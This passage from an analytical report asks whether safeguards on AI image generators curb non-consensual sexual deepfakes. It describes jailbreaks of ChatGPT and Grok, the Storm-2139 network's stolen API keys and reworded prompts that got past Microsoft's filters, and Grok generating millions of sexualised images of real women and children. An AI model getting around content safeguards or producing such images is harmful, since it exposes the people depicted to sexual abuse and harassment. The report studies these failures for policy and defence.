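Surveys reach some of those people, but estimates of how many there are vary widely. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. A year later, 8% of 1,314 teenagers surveyed for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) said they had made sexual content with AI. The Jerusalem Post reports that 55.3% of 557 American teenagers in a 2026 study led by Chad Steel of George Mason University had made at least one "nudified" image.

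Growth can't plausibly explain all of the difference between these figures. Common Sense Media's definition included suggestive images and pictures of the teenagers themselves, so its 8% covers much more than NCII. Steel's result is almost seven times as high for the same age group, and differences in question wording and recruitment may explain part of the gap. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the three figures would mean 20, 80 or 553 makers. Teenagers may also hide or exaggerate what they did, so none of the figures is a good basis for estimating how many people a safeguard could stop.

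Thorn's survey is more useful on how young makers got started. Among the 24 people who admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else, 71% had learned about the tools through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link that someone sent them (they could give more than one answer). About 70% said they had downloaded the app they used from their device's app store. With so few people, the 71% could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points, and some respondents named ordinary photo editors or sharing sites when asked what they had used. But the answers fit the evidence that nudify apps have appeared in official stores and been advertised on social media.

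Their reasons also sound more like impulse than determination. One boy wanted revenge for bullying, an 18-year-old woman did it on a dare, and another boy was curious. About 27% had never shown the result to anyone.

A 17-year-old boy told Common Sense Media that there were "no hurdles" and that "you can just do it right there". Someone who learns about a nudify app from a social media feed and installs it from an app store may never encounter a commercial generator's refusal. Stricter rules for app stores, search engines and advertising would make it harder for that person to find or install the app, while a better filter on a general-purpose generator would mainly help with young people who try that generator first.

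## Security tests and theft of access to commercial generators

Forum studies and surveys mostly describe people who made their images without commercial generators, so they provide little evidence of how well those generators' safeguards withstand a deliberate attack. Security researchers test this by trying to get prohibited images and recording how often they succeed. Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access to its generators provides a record of people who wanted the images for themselves, which the tests lack.

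### What a success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a prohibited image. Two tests of the same generator can give very different rates, depending on who judges the images and how the testers count repeated tries.

Large tests often use another AI model to judge the pictures, because people are slow and disagree about borderline cases. The judge's mistakes matter most when the true failure rate is low. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless picture in a hundred, a generator that never fails will appear to fail 1% of the time. That is about twice the 0.52% rate that OpenAI reported in the sexual category for the better version of its newest generator.

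The judge also needs a definition of harm. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that The Guardian found several chatbots that removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove a dress. A tester who looked only for nudity would count the pictures without hijabs as harmless, but a woman whose colleagues passed around such a picture of her might disagree.

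Repeated attempts also make the success rate harder to interpret. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts, tries each one ten times, and gets a prohibited image in 2% of the 1,000 attempts. If every prompt has a 2% chance of working on each try, about 18 will work at least once. But the same 2% could come from two prompts that work every time and 98 that never do. Although fewer prompts work in the second case, anyone who learns one of the two can get a prohibited image whenever they like until the provider fixes the problem.

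Even a test that produces no prohibited images can miss a weakness in the safeguards. If 100 attempts produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, someone who made another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a prohibited image to rule out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level.

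### How bans change the arithmetic

If people can keep trying without penalty, a safeguard that rarely fails stops only those who give up quickly. Account bans change this because each blocked attempt puts the user's access at risk.

Suppose a user has a chance *s* of getting the image on each attempt, and a chance *b* of losing the account after each failed attempt. If the user keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of getting the image first is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

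| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts, no bans | 1% ban risk per failure | 5% ban risk per failure | 20% ban risk per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 2% | 87% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 7% | 99.9% | 88% | 60% | 27% |

The ban risks are invented, since providers don't publish theirs, but the success rates are realistic. The 0.5% is close to OpenAI's result for its newest generator, and the 2% is close to its result for the one before. The *International AI Safety Report* found that, in sophisticated attacks on AI systems in general, half of attackers got through within ten tries, which is roughly 7% per try if the tries are independent.

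Bans are a powerful safeguard even when filters are imperfect. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a 5% risk of a ban per attempt cuts the user's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts from 39% to 9%. Without bans, the provider would have to make its filters about five times as reliable to achieve the same reduction.

Bans are much less effective if the user can easily open another account. With five accounts, the 9% rises to 38%, almost the same as with no bans. Harsher bans also hurt honest customers. If the filters mistakenly flag 1% of innocent requests, a designer who makes 1,000 pictures will get about ten flags. At a 5% ban risk per flag, the designer has a 40% chance of losing the account. A provider can reduce this problem by having people review the flags, or by treating a request that involves a child more severely than a borderline swimsuit picture.

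The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but real attackers can copy prompts that worked for somebody else, so their chances can improve quickly.

### What testers found in 2026

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British start-up whose business is finding weaknesses in AI systems, told the BBC that a simple, innocent-looking prompt could make ChatGPT produce graphic images. The BBC's account, which Capital FM also published as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, describes pictures of severe injuries, nudity and a frightened young woman tied up and gagged. The people in the pictures were AI-generated adults.

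The security company Malwarebytes points out that Mindgard's prompt got past both checks described in OpenAI's documentation, one on the request and one on the finished image. In a later test by OpenAI, such checks provided most of the protection against hostile sexual prompts, so a prompt that gets past all of them may face little further resistance.

Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the change. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes and still got disturbing images.

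Mindgard had found earlier in the year that it could get ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image made using another method. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the June jailbreak also worked on Grok, where users had needed no jailbreak a few months before.

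Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the BBC saw some of the images and OpenAI changed its safeguards, so the weakness was real. It's harder to say how serious it was, because the BBC's account gives no success rate or number of attempts, and Mindgard's staff are unusually good at getting around safeguards. OpenAI's fix may have stopped most people who merely copied the prompt, even though it didn't stop the experts who could adapt it.

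In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had bypassed the filters OpenAI and Google use against nude images, and that newer models were apparently even more vulnerable.

OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. Its newest generator failed less often than the previous one on hostile sexual prompts, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Both findings could be right, because a company can make its generator more resistant to a fixed set of hostile prompts without making it more resistant to someone who invents new ones. Newer models also follow instructions more closely and draw more realistic people, so a trick that used to produce a botched picture may now produce a convincing nude.

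Researchers can track progress better by repeating the same test. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring tests on six image generators and found real improvement at only one company. The tests covered political fakes, which a company may tolerate while tightening its rules on nudity, so the result doesn't transfer directly to sexual images. But it suggests that safeguards don't automatically improve as models do.

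Rumman Chowdhury, who evaluates AI models and took no part in Mindgard's research, described the contest to the BBC as "a game of cat and mouse". The BBC also noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks in every AI system it tested in 2025. A determined expert can therefore probably get something prohibited out of any commercial generator, at least for a while. The safeguards may still work against most users, who are not experts.

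### Storm-2139

Bans have little effect on people who use someone else's account, as the members of Storm-2139 did. According to a May 2025 article by Microsoft, that case began in July 2024, when its staff noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen API key, a code that lets software use a paid service, to make sexualised images of celebrities. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

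Microsoft alleges that the group took keys that customers had left exposed on public websites and used them to break into its Azure OpenAI Service. The service gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. The network had three tiers. Creators wrote the software, and what Microsoft calls providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users made the images.

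The result was thousands of abusive images, many of them sexually explicit and others misogynistic, violent or hateful. Microsoft says the targets included celebrities, women and people of colour.

A valid key got users past the account safeguard, but filters still rejected some prompts. Investigators found that users reworded rejected prompts, shared ways around the filters and entered thousands of malicious prompts. Stolen access gave them more chances to get past the filters at little risk. Microsoft says it has since dealt with the methods they used.

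Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes seven unnamed users, four of whom allegedly made abusive images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three allegedly gained unlawful access but did not appear to break the content rules. They may have wanted to use an expensive service without paying. A count of stolen accounts would therefore overstate the number of people making abusive images.

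#### The lawsuit

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December 2024. The filings remained secret until 10 January 2025. By then, the judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, explains that the company wanted the site partly for evidence about who ran the scheme and how it made money. Microsoft had also cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

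The seizure led members of the group to speculate in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, which helped investigators identify people in the group.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint to name four people it accused of developing or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It had also identified a developer in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating any criminal case. It kept the right to bring those claims again.

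Microsoft's legal claims mostly concern the break-in rather than the pictures. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) lists computer fraud, copyright and trademark violations, racketeering, and interference with Microsoft's property and contracts. Microsoft could bring these claims because the group had used the company's servers and its customers' keys. A company that publishes an open-weight model has no comparable claim against someone who runs a copy at home, because that person hasn't broken into anything.

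Microsoft attaches data called Content Credentials to pictures from its generators, recording that AI made them. This evidence, which police often lack, also helped the company's investigators trace many of the images to their source.

Microsoft (2025) says in its *Digital Defense Report* that it sent extensive criminal referrals to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol in March 2025. The report mentions no arrests or court judgment, so the accusations against the four named defendants remain allegations.

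#### What the case says about displacement

People used stolen access to DALL·E in 2024, nearly two years after Stable Diffusion became free to download. If the open models had been a perfect substitute, users would have had little reason to pay criminals for access to a generator with safeguards. Some probably wanted better pictures or didn't want to set up their own software. Blocking these users may therefore have prevented some images or lowered their quality.

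According to the complaint, Krysiak and Tấn also had versions of the software for several other companies' AI services, and Yuen had one for Google's cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If Microsoft alone had improved its security, the group could have switched to keys stolen from another company's customers. The industry can prevent this kind of switch more easily than a move to open-weight models, because every company involved can revoke keys and warn its customers.

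### Do real users bother?

A success rate measures how often attempts to get prohibited images from a generator succeed, not how many attempts people make. A generator with a 0.5% success rate would produce 5,000 prohibited images if users made a million attempts, while one with a 50% rate would produce only 500 if users made 1,000 attempts.

Some ordinary users try to get around commercial safeguards. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), a newsletter item, reports that people on Reddit exchanged tips for getting the two companies' chatbots to produce such pictures, until Reddit banned the forum. Sharing tips lets people with no particular skill use what a few others have discovered. But we can't tell from the forum's existence how many readers tried the tips or how often they worked.

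Other evidence suggests that jailbreaks produce a fairly small part of the total. Cui and colleagues saw few jailbroken general-purpose services on the 4chan board they studied, where users posted 24,105 fakes in 41 days. That count is probably higher than the "thousands" of images in the whole Storm-2139 case. Neither number includes pictures that people kept to themselves. The providers' logs would be a much better source.

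Testers also behave differently from the malicious users they imitate. They are paid to persist, and they don't expect the police to investigate them. Their results are least informative about CSAM, because American law forbids them to test for it. An outside tester can't lawfully find out whether a generator that produces nude adults under attack would still refuse every sexual request involving a child.

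Testers also cannot measure whether the risk of later detection stops people from trying. Microsoft says its lawsuit had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the network. It reports that some users fell silent after the seizure while others posted warnings, but those who fell silent may have either stopped or moved to a more private channel. One anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service in the network had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have exaggerated, but if the figure was right, the seven users in the complaint were about one in 500, a low risk for someone using another person's key.

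Microsoft has published better evidence on deterrence and disruption for a different crime. After it acted in 2023 against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a program that ransomware gangs use, the average number of servers controlling those copies fell by 68%, but Microsoft detected the number rising again between March and July 2025. A similar before-and-after count for Storm-2139 would have to follow users who switched to another company's stolen keys or to an open-weight model, where Microsoft could no longer see them.

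## What happened when Grok's safeguards were weak

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave users of X, his social network, an image editor that would sexualise a photograph of a real person on request, with little need for a jailbreak. By then, Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than three years, and anyone with a search engine could find a nudify service. The new editor still made a very large difference, which suggests that those tools had not been serving everyone who wanted such pictures. Weak safeguards only partly explain that difference.

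### From launch to restrictions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X. Users can reply to somebody's post, tag Grok and ask it to change the picture, and the result appears in the same thread for everyone to see. In late December, Musk announced that users could also edit any image on X with one click. The feature took off on 29 December, according to CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

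The New York Times found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold rise (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to show people in revealing clothes, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Its safeguards were based on how much skin was visible, not on whether the person in the photograph had consented. Shortly before the surge, Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools, according to a CNN report cited by Indicator. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents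 that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, a restriction that, according to Quartz, applied to paying users too. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but would still put women in some other close-fitting clothes. When they published on 22 January, the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

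IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation in June found Grok still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Virginia sued in November and says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results from Grok shortly before then.

### Counting the images

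CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The 12,995 included 101 images that appeared to show sexualised children. CCDH checked these by hand and estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 such images in total.

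The sample is large enough that sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million. The estimate of 23,000 is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures. Even if CCDH classified every picture correctly, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects its estimate of 3 million much more than sampling error does. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It didn't look at the prompts or the original pictures, so the 3 million includes images of people who never existed, people who were already wearing a swimsuit, and people who asked for a picture of themselves. Indicator noticed that a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult performers, some of them AI-generated, who were using the trend to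 promote themselves. The number of images that were NCII must therefore be lower than 3 million, by an unknown amount.

Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, but CCDH didn't make that claim. A picture of a child in a swimsuit could meet CCDH's definition without being illegal, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing criminal material. Some of the 23,000 may well be CSAM, but nobody has published a count of how many are.

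Two other counts suggest that CCDH's total is the right order of magnitude. The Times had two AI models examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women. That comes to 1.8 million in nine days, or about 140 a minute. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours, or roughly 110 a minute.

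According to the Times's figure, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied a few weeks later produced about 590 fakes a day. Those fakes were mostly explicit, unlike most of Grok's images, so someone who wanted a pornographic fake would have found Grok a poor replacement for a nudify service. The surge therefore came largely from milder images, which outside tools could also make but which few people had apparently looked for.

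### What still got through in February and March

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) looked at what happened after the restrictions. X refused their request for research access under European law, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March and saved the latest conversations. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

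An open-weight AI model read each conversation and compared the before and after pictures. It flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made one. A researcher checked them all and rejected 42%, which left 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

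The researchers had one person do the final check because they didn't want to expose more of the team to the images. Some judgments were difficult, and three annotators who labelled a smaller set disagreed about what counted as intimate and whether a picture showed a real person. But the cases appeared throughout the five weeks, so one bad day or misread thread can't explain the result.

Most of the requests asked for changes to clothing, pose, body shape or surroundings rather than for outright nudity, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Requests for swimwear, which X had specifically promised to block, made up only 5.2%. The safeguard that failed was apparently the check on requests, which may have judged each edit separately when the harm came from the combination. Without the same breakdown for early January, we can't tell whether users had changed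 what they asked for or swimwear had never been as dominant as the news coverage suggested.

The account safeguards seem to have been weak as well. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, most of whom appeared only once. Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the cases, or about 34 each. X could easily have noticed them, because they did this in public and X had by then limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The true concentration is probably higher, because the sample includes only some conversations and so makes many repeat users look like one-time users. These figures show the split between casual and determined users in practice, but only among people willing to pay.

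About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study classes 22.7% of targets as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. These three figures are unreliable, because the model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time in a check, and human annotators often disagreed too. Fontana and colleagues think the share of private individuals is an underestimate, but with that much error it could also be too high. A tool that works on whatever people post to X will mostly be used on people who post a lot, so its targets may not resemble those of an app that works on a photograph from someone's phone.

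### Why the two studies can't be subtracted

CCDH's 65% and the later 3% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the restrictions stopped 95% of the abuse.

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 19 February to 27 March 2026 |
| Who could make images through Grok on X | Everyone, until the last day or so | Paying users |
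| What they examined | 20,000 images | 50,041 conversations with an image |
| What counted | Any photorealistic person in a sexual situation or revealing clothing | A request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Consent | Not assessed | Inferred from how the user worded the request |
| Share that counted | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |

If only one in ten of CCDH's sexualised images had met the stricter definition, the January rate would have been 6.5%, and the fall to 3.05% would be about half, not 95%. If one in twenty had met it, the rate would have barely changed. These proportions are invented, but neither study rules them out.

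The total number of images also fell after the paywall, so the number of abusive ones could have dropped a great deal even if their share stayed the same. Fontana and colleagues say their data can't show whether NCII on Grok rose, fell or held steady. Researchers could settle whether the rate changed by applying the later study's method to images and requests saved from early January.

ISD's study of nudify tools comes closer to a before-and-after measure because it used the same search for the whole period. It found over 428,000 posts between 1 November and 1 April in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January, but over 33,000 came in February and over 15,000 in March.

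ISD writes that Grok "appears to have stopped" producing what these users asked for, but Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases from the same weeks show that it hadn't stopped entirely. ISD's count also shows that users were still making these requests in thousands of posts, though possibly from fewer people, two months after X announced that this would no longer work.

### What the surge shows about demand

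Grok's surge in sexualised images in early January is evidence against the argument that safeguards are futile. Other tools were available and even advertised on X, where ISD found more than 5,700 direct links to commercial nudify services. X sent about 1.3 million visits to the ten most popular nudify sites from December to February, and Grok posted more than that many sexualised images of women in nine days. Visits and images aren't directly comparable, and nobody surveyed Grok's users about what they had used before, but it's very unlikely that most of them were already making such pictures elsewhere. The surge also didn't come from the most committed CSAM offenders, who mostly avoid cloud services.

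Many people were therefore willing to sexualise a stranger's photograph if it took one reply, but hadn't bothered to find a website that would do it. Grok could have prevented many of these images by refusing, at least for as long as those people didn't look elsewhere.

As an experiment, though, the episode is seriously flawed because several things changed at once. Grok was already permissive before December. Kamachee and colleagues found that sexual communities on Reddit were discussing Grok Imagine in November, but there was no surge then. In December, xAI made the process more convenient. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that people used to go through: find a tool, get a photograph of the target, make the fake and post it somewhere. On X, people could do all four in one step. The first big fall in January also came after a paywall limited access, but before X made Grok refuse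 more requests. Both changes support the idea that friction matters, but they don't isolate the effect of a refusal.

#### Novelty

Some of the surge was surely a fad. Indicator predicted that the requests would probably peter out as the trend passed, and ISD's counts did fall, including by more than half between February and March, after X had made its main changes. But the steepest fall came just as X introduced its restrictions, so no one can say how quickly interest would have faded by itself. Safeguards still matter even for users whose interest is brief. People who join in for a week are the least likely to install a model at home instead, and their losing interest does little to help a woman whose picture they have already altered.

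#### Public display

Many users seem to have acted mainly for the audience. They posted requests under women's own photographs, often in threads that became steadily more vulgar, and Grok replied where the woman and her followers would see it. Some requests weren't sexual. ISD concludes that humiliation and control were motives alongside sexual gratification.

A nudify service is a poor substitute because the user has to post the picture from their own account and take responsibility for it. If public display was the main attraction, a refusal on X prevents a kind of harassment that outside tools don't easily replace. In that case, a chatbot used in private shouldn't produce a similar surge, even if its safeguards were just as weak. Grok's app and website stayed permissive for longer and had no audience, so data on their use would test this, but xAI hasn't published any and outside researchers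 can't see private use.

#### Imitation

Each public image also showed other people that the request worked. Conger and colleagues date the surge of interest to Musk's own post on 31 December, but comparing their total with CCDH's suggests that use was already climbing. CCDH's count starts two days earlier and is about 200,000 images higher. That would mean roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, compared with perhaps 16,000 a day in the week before and almost 490,000 a day afterwards. This is a rough estimate, because the two totals may not come from identical data. If it's about right, the new feature started the rise, and Musk's post, the news coverage and other people's pictures could then have driven it much higher. ISD found that news coverage of AI-made NCII rose 5.6-fold from December to January, with Grok as the visible cause.

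These three explanations overlap, and each fits the evidence better than the claim that outside tools had already satisfied the demand. But they also limit the lesson, which is strongest for generators built into social networks and much weaker for those whose pictures only the customer sees.

### Where the users went afterwards

Researchers would most like to know what people did after Grok refused them or asked for money, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this. The image counts stop on 8 January, and the later study follows conversations on X, so neither would show whether a user left for a nudify service.

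ISD's traffic estimates for nudify sites cover December to March, before and after the restrictions, but ISD reports them only as a monthly average. Weekly figures for the same sites would show whether visits jumped after 9 or 14 January, and the number of visitors arriving from X would be more informative. Even these data would be hard to interpret, because the news coverage may have sent curious people to such sites whether or not they had used Grok.

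Some users probably moved from Grok on X to the nearest alternative, Grok's own app or website, where the January restrictions didn't at first apply. Others could pay to keep using the feature. According to an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, the paywall earned money from the feature without dealing with the risk. It still seems to have deterred many people, since the number of images fell sharply, but it's unknown whether they gave up or went elsewhere.

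The episode may also have increased the use of outside tools. Someone who had never thought of undressing a colleague's photograph might have done it once on X, learned that the technology works, and looked for another tool when Grok began to refuse. If so, the harm would continue after the safeguards were fixed. There are no data on whether this happened.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days, though the formal cases have moved much more slowly. India's technology ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content and punish the users responsible, and French officials widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes. By late January, Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*.

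The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission said it would examine whether X did this before deploying Grok's features in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case still had no outcome in early December. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One described the spread of CSAM on X as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it.

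Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has been investigating X since 12 January. It soon found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok as a standalone tool, because the law covers services where users share content with each other, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Someone who switched from X to Grok's website in January could therefore keep using the same generator outside the investigation's reach. In February, Ofcom announced that its staff would test X and Grok using their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

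Ofcom has since narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It has not reached a provisional finding and plans another update this year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

American cases rely on a mixture of laws. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over sexual images of them. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the abusers had used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. In July, xAI itself sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). It also tried and failed to block a Minnesota law against nudify tools, which has been in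 force since August (TechSpot, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*).

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under consumer protection law. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against the company. Both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also claims that offering the tool without adequate safeguards is an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

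X replied that it prohibits such images, that users deliberately got around its safeguards, and that it has since strengthened them. This may be true of some of the images, particularly those from after January. It is much less convincing for the first week of January, when users could post a plain request in public and Grok would usually carry it out as long as it stopped short of nudity.

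## What happened when sites closed and laws passed

Grok gave people an easy new way to make sexual fakes. In spring 2025, by contrast, the US Congress passed a law against publishing them, the best-known website for them closed, and Civitai deleted its models of real people. Activity on other sites then rose, which would be unexpected if people mostly gave up when they lost a source. However, the closures did not necessarily cause the rise.

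### A law and a closure in one week

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May. Between those dates, a large sexual deepfake site called MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the legislation prompted the provider's decision.

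MrDeepFakes had itself filled a gap left by a closure. It launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018.

Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University examined what happened next in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They counted posts on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the 4chan request board that Cui and colleagues later studied. They withheld the names of the other two, calling them Website A and Website B.

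### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A site's traffic can change for many reasons, so simply comparing counts before and after the events would be misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining data from comparison groups that the event shouldn't have affected. Their comparison groups were sections of the same sites devoted to other kinds of pornography.

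Suppose a section for fakes had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before the event. One comparison section had 80, 90 and 100 posts, and another had 120, 130 and 140. Their average matches the fakes section exactly. If the two comparison sections have 90 and 150 posts in the week after the event, the method predicts their average, 120, for the fakes section. If the fakes section actually has 170, the estimated effect is 50 extra posts. In practice, software chooses how much weight each comparison section gets, and the match is never perfect.

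To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the event had targeted that one. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the event. If the fakes section ranks first out of 27, the probability of that by chance is about 1 in 27, or a p-value of 0.037. The smallest possible p-value therefore depends on the number of sections, and with ten it is 0.10.

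### More posts on all three sites

The fakes sections had more posts than predicted on all three sites.

| | Website A | Website B | 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | Fakes and deepfakes | Images tagged as AI-generated | Adult requests |
| Extra posts a week | 737 | 103 | 3,294 |
| Extra posts as a share of average weekly posts | 47% | 11% | 32% |
| Rank of the change | 1st of 27 | 1st of 51 | 1st of 10 |
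| p-value | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

The percentages compare the extra posts with the section's average over the whole 48 weeks. Newly active contributors, meaning people who hadn't posted for two months, also exceeded the estimate, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week on Website B. 4chan users are anonymous, so nobody could count the newly active contributors there.

Two other sections of Website B showed no clear change. Posts tagged as fakes were 17 a week above the estimate and posts tagged as celebrities were 65 a week below it, but comparison sections often showed changes at least as striking. Users choose the tags, so some may have stopped using the more incriminating ones. The AI-generated tag also covers pictures of invented people, so it is a poor measure of NCII.

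The 4chan figure includes replies as well as requests. The board had about 12 posts per thread, so 3,294 extra posts might mean only about 280 extra threads. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes. Most of these seemed to concern private individuals, whom requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity to other sites rather than reducing it. Their figures are good evidence that this kind of posting didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence that the law or the closure caused the rise.

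### Why the rise may not be displacement

MrDeepFakes was too small to account for the increase by itself. Over about seven years, 1,880 people had contributed 48,734 posts, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Its extra contributors add up to about 2,550 over the 23 weeks after the House vote, more than the total number of people who had ever posted on MrDeepFakes. Something else must have contributed, even though people who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes may have begun posting elsewhere and the site was probably busier in its last years than its average suggests.

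Better tools are an obvious possible explanation for the rise. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and one of them, Wan, was later used to make most of the videos on the 4chan board. Better AI tools would increase posts in a section for AI fakes without affecting a section for amateur photographs. A comparison with a synthetic control built from other pornography would then show a rise even if Congress had done nothing and MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The closure may even have slowed the growth of AI fakes.

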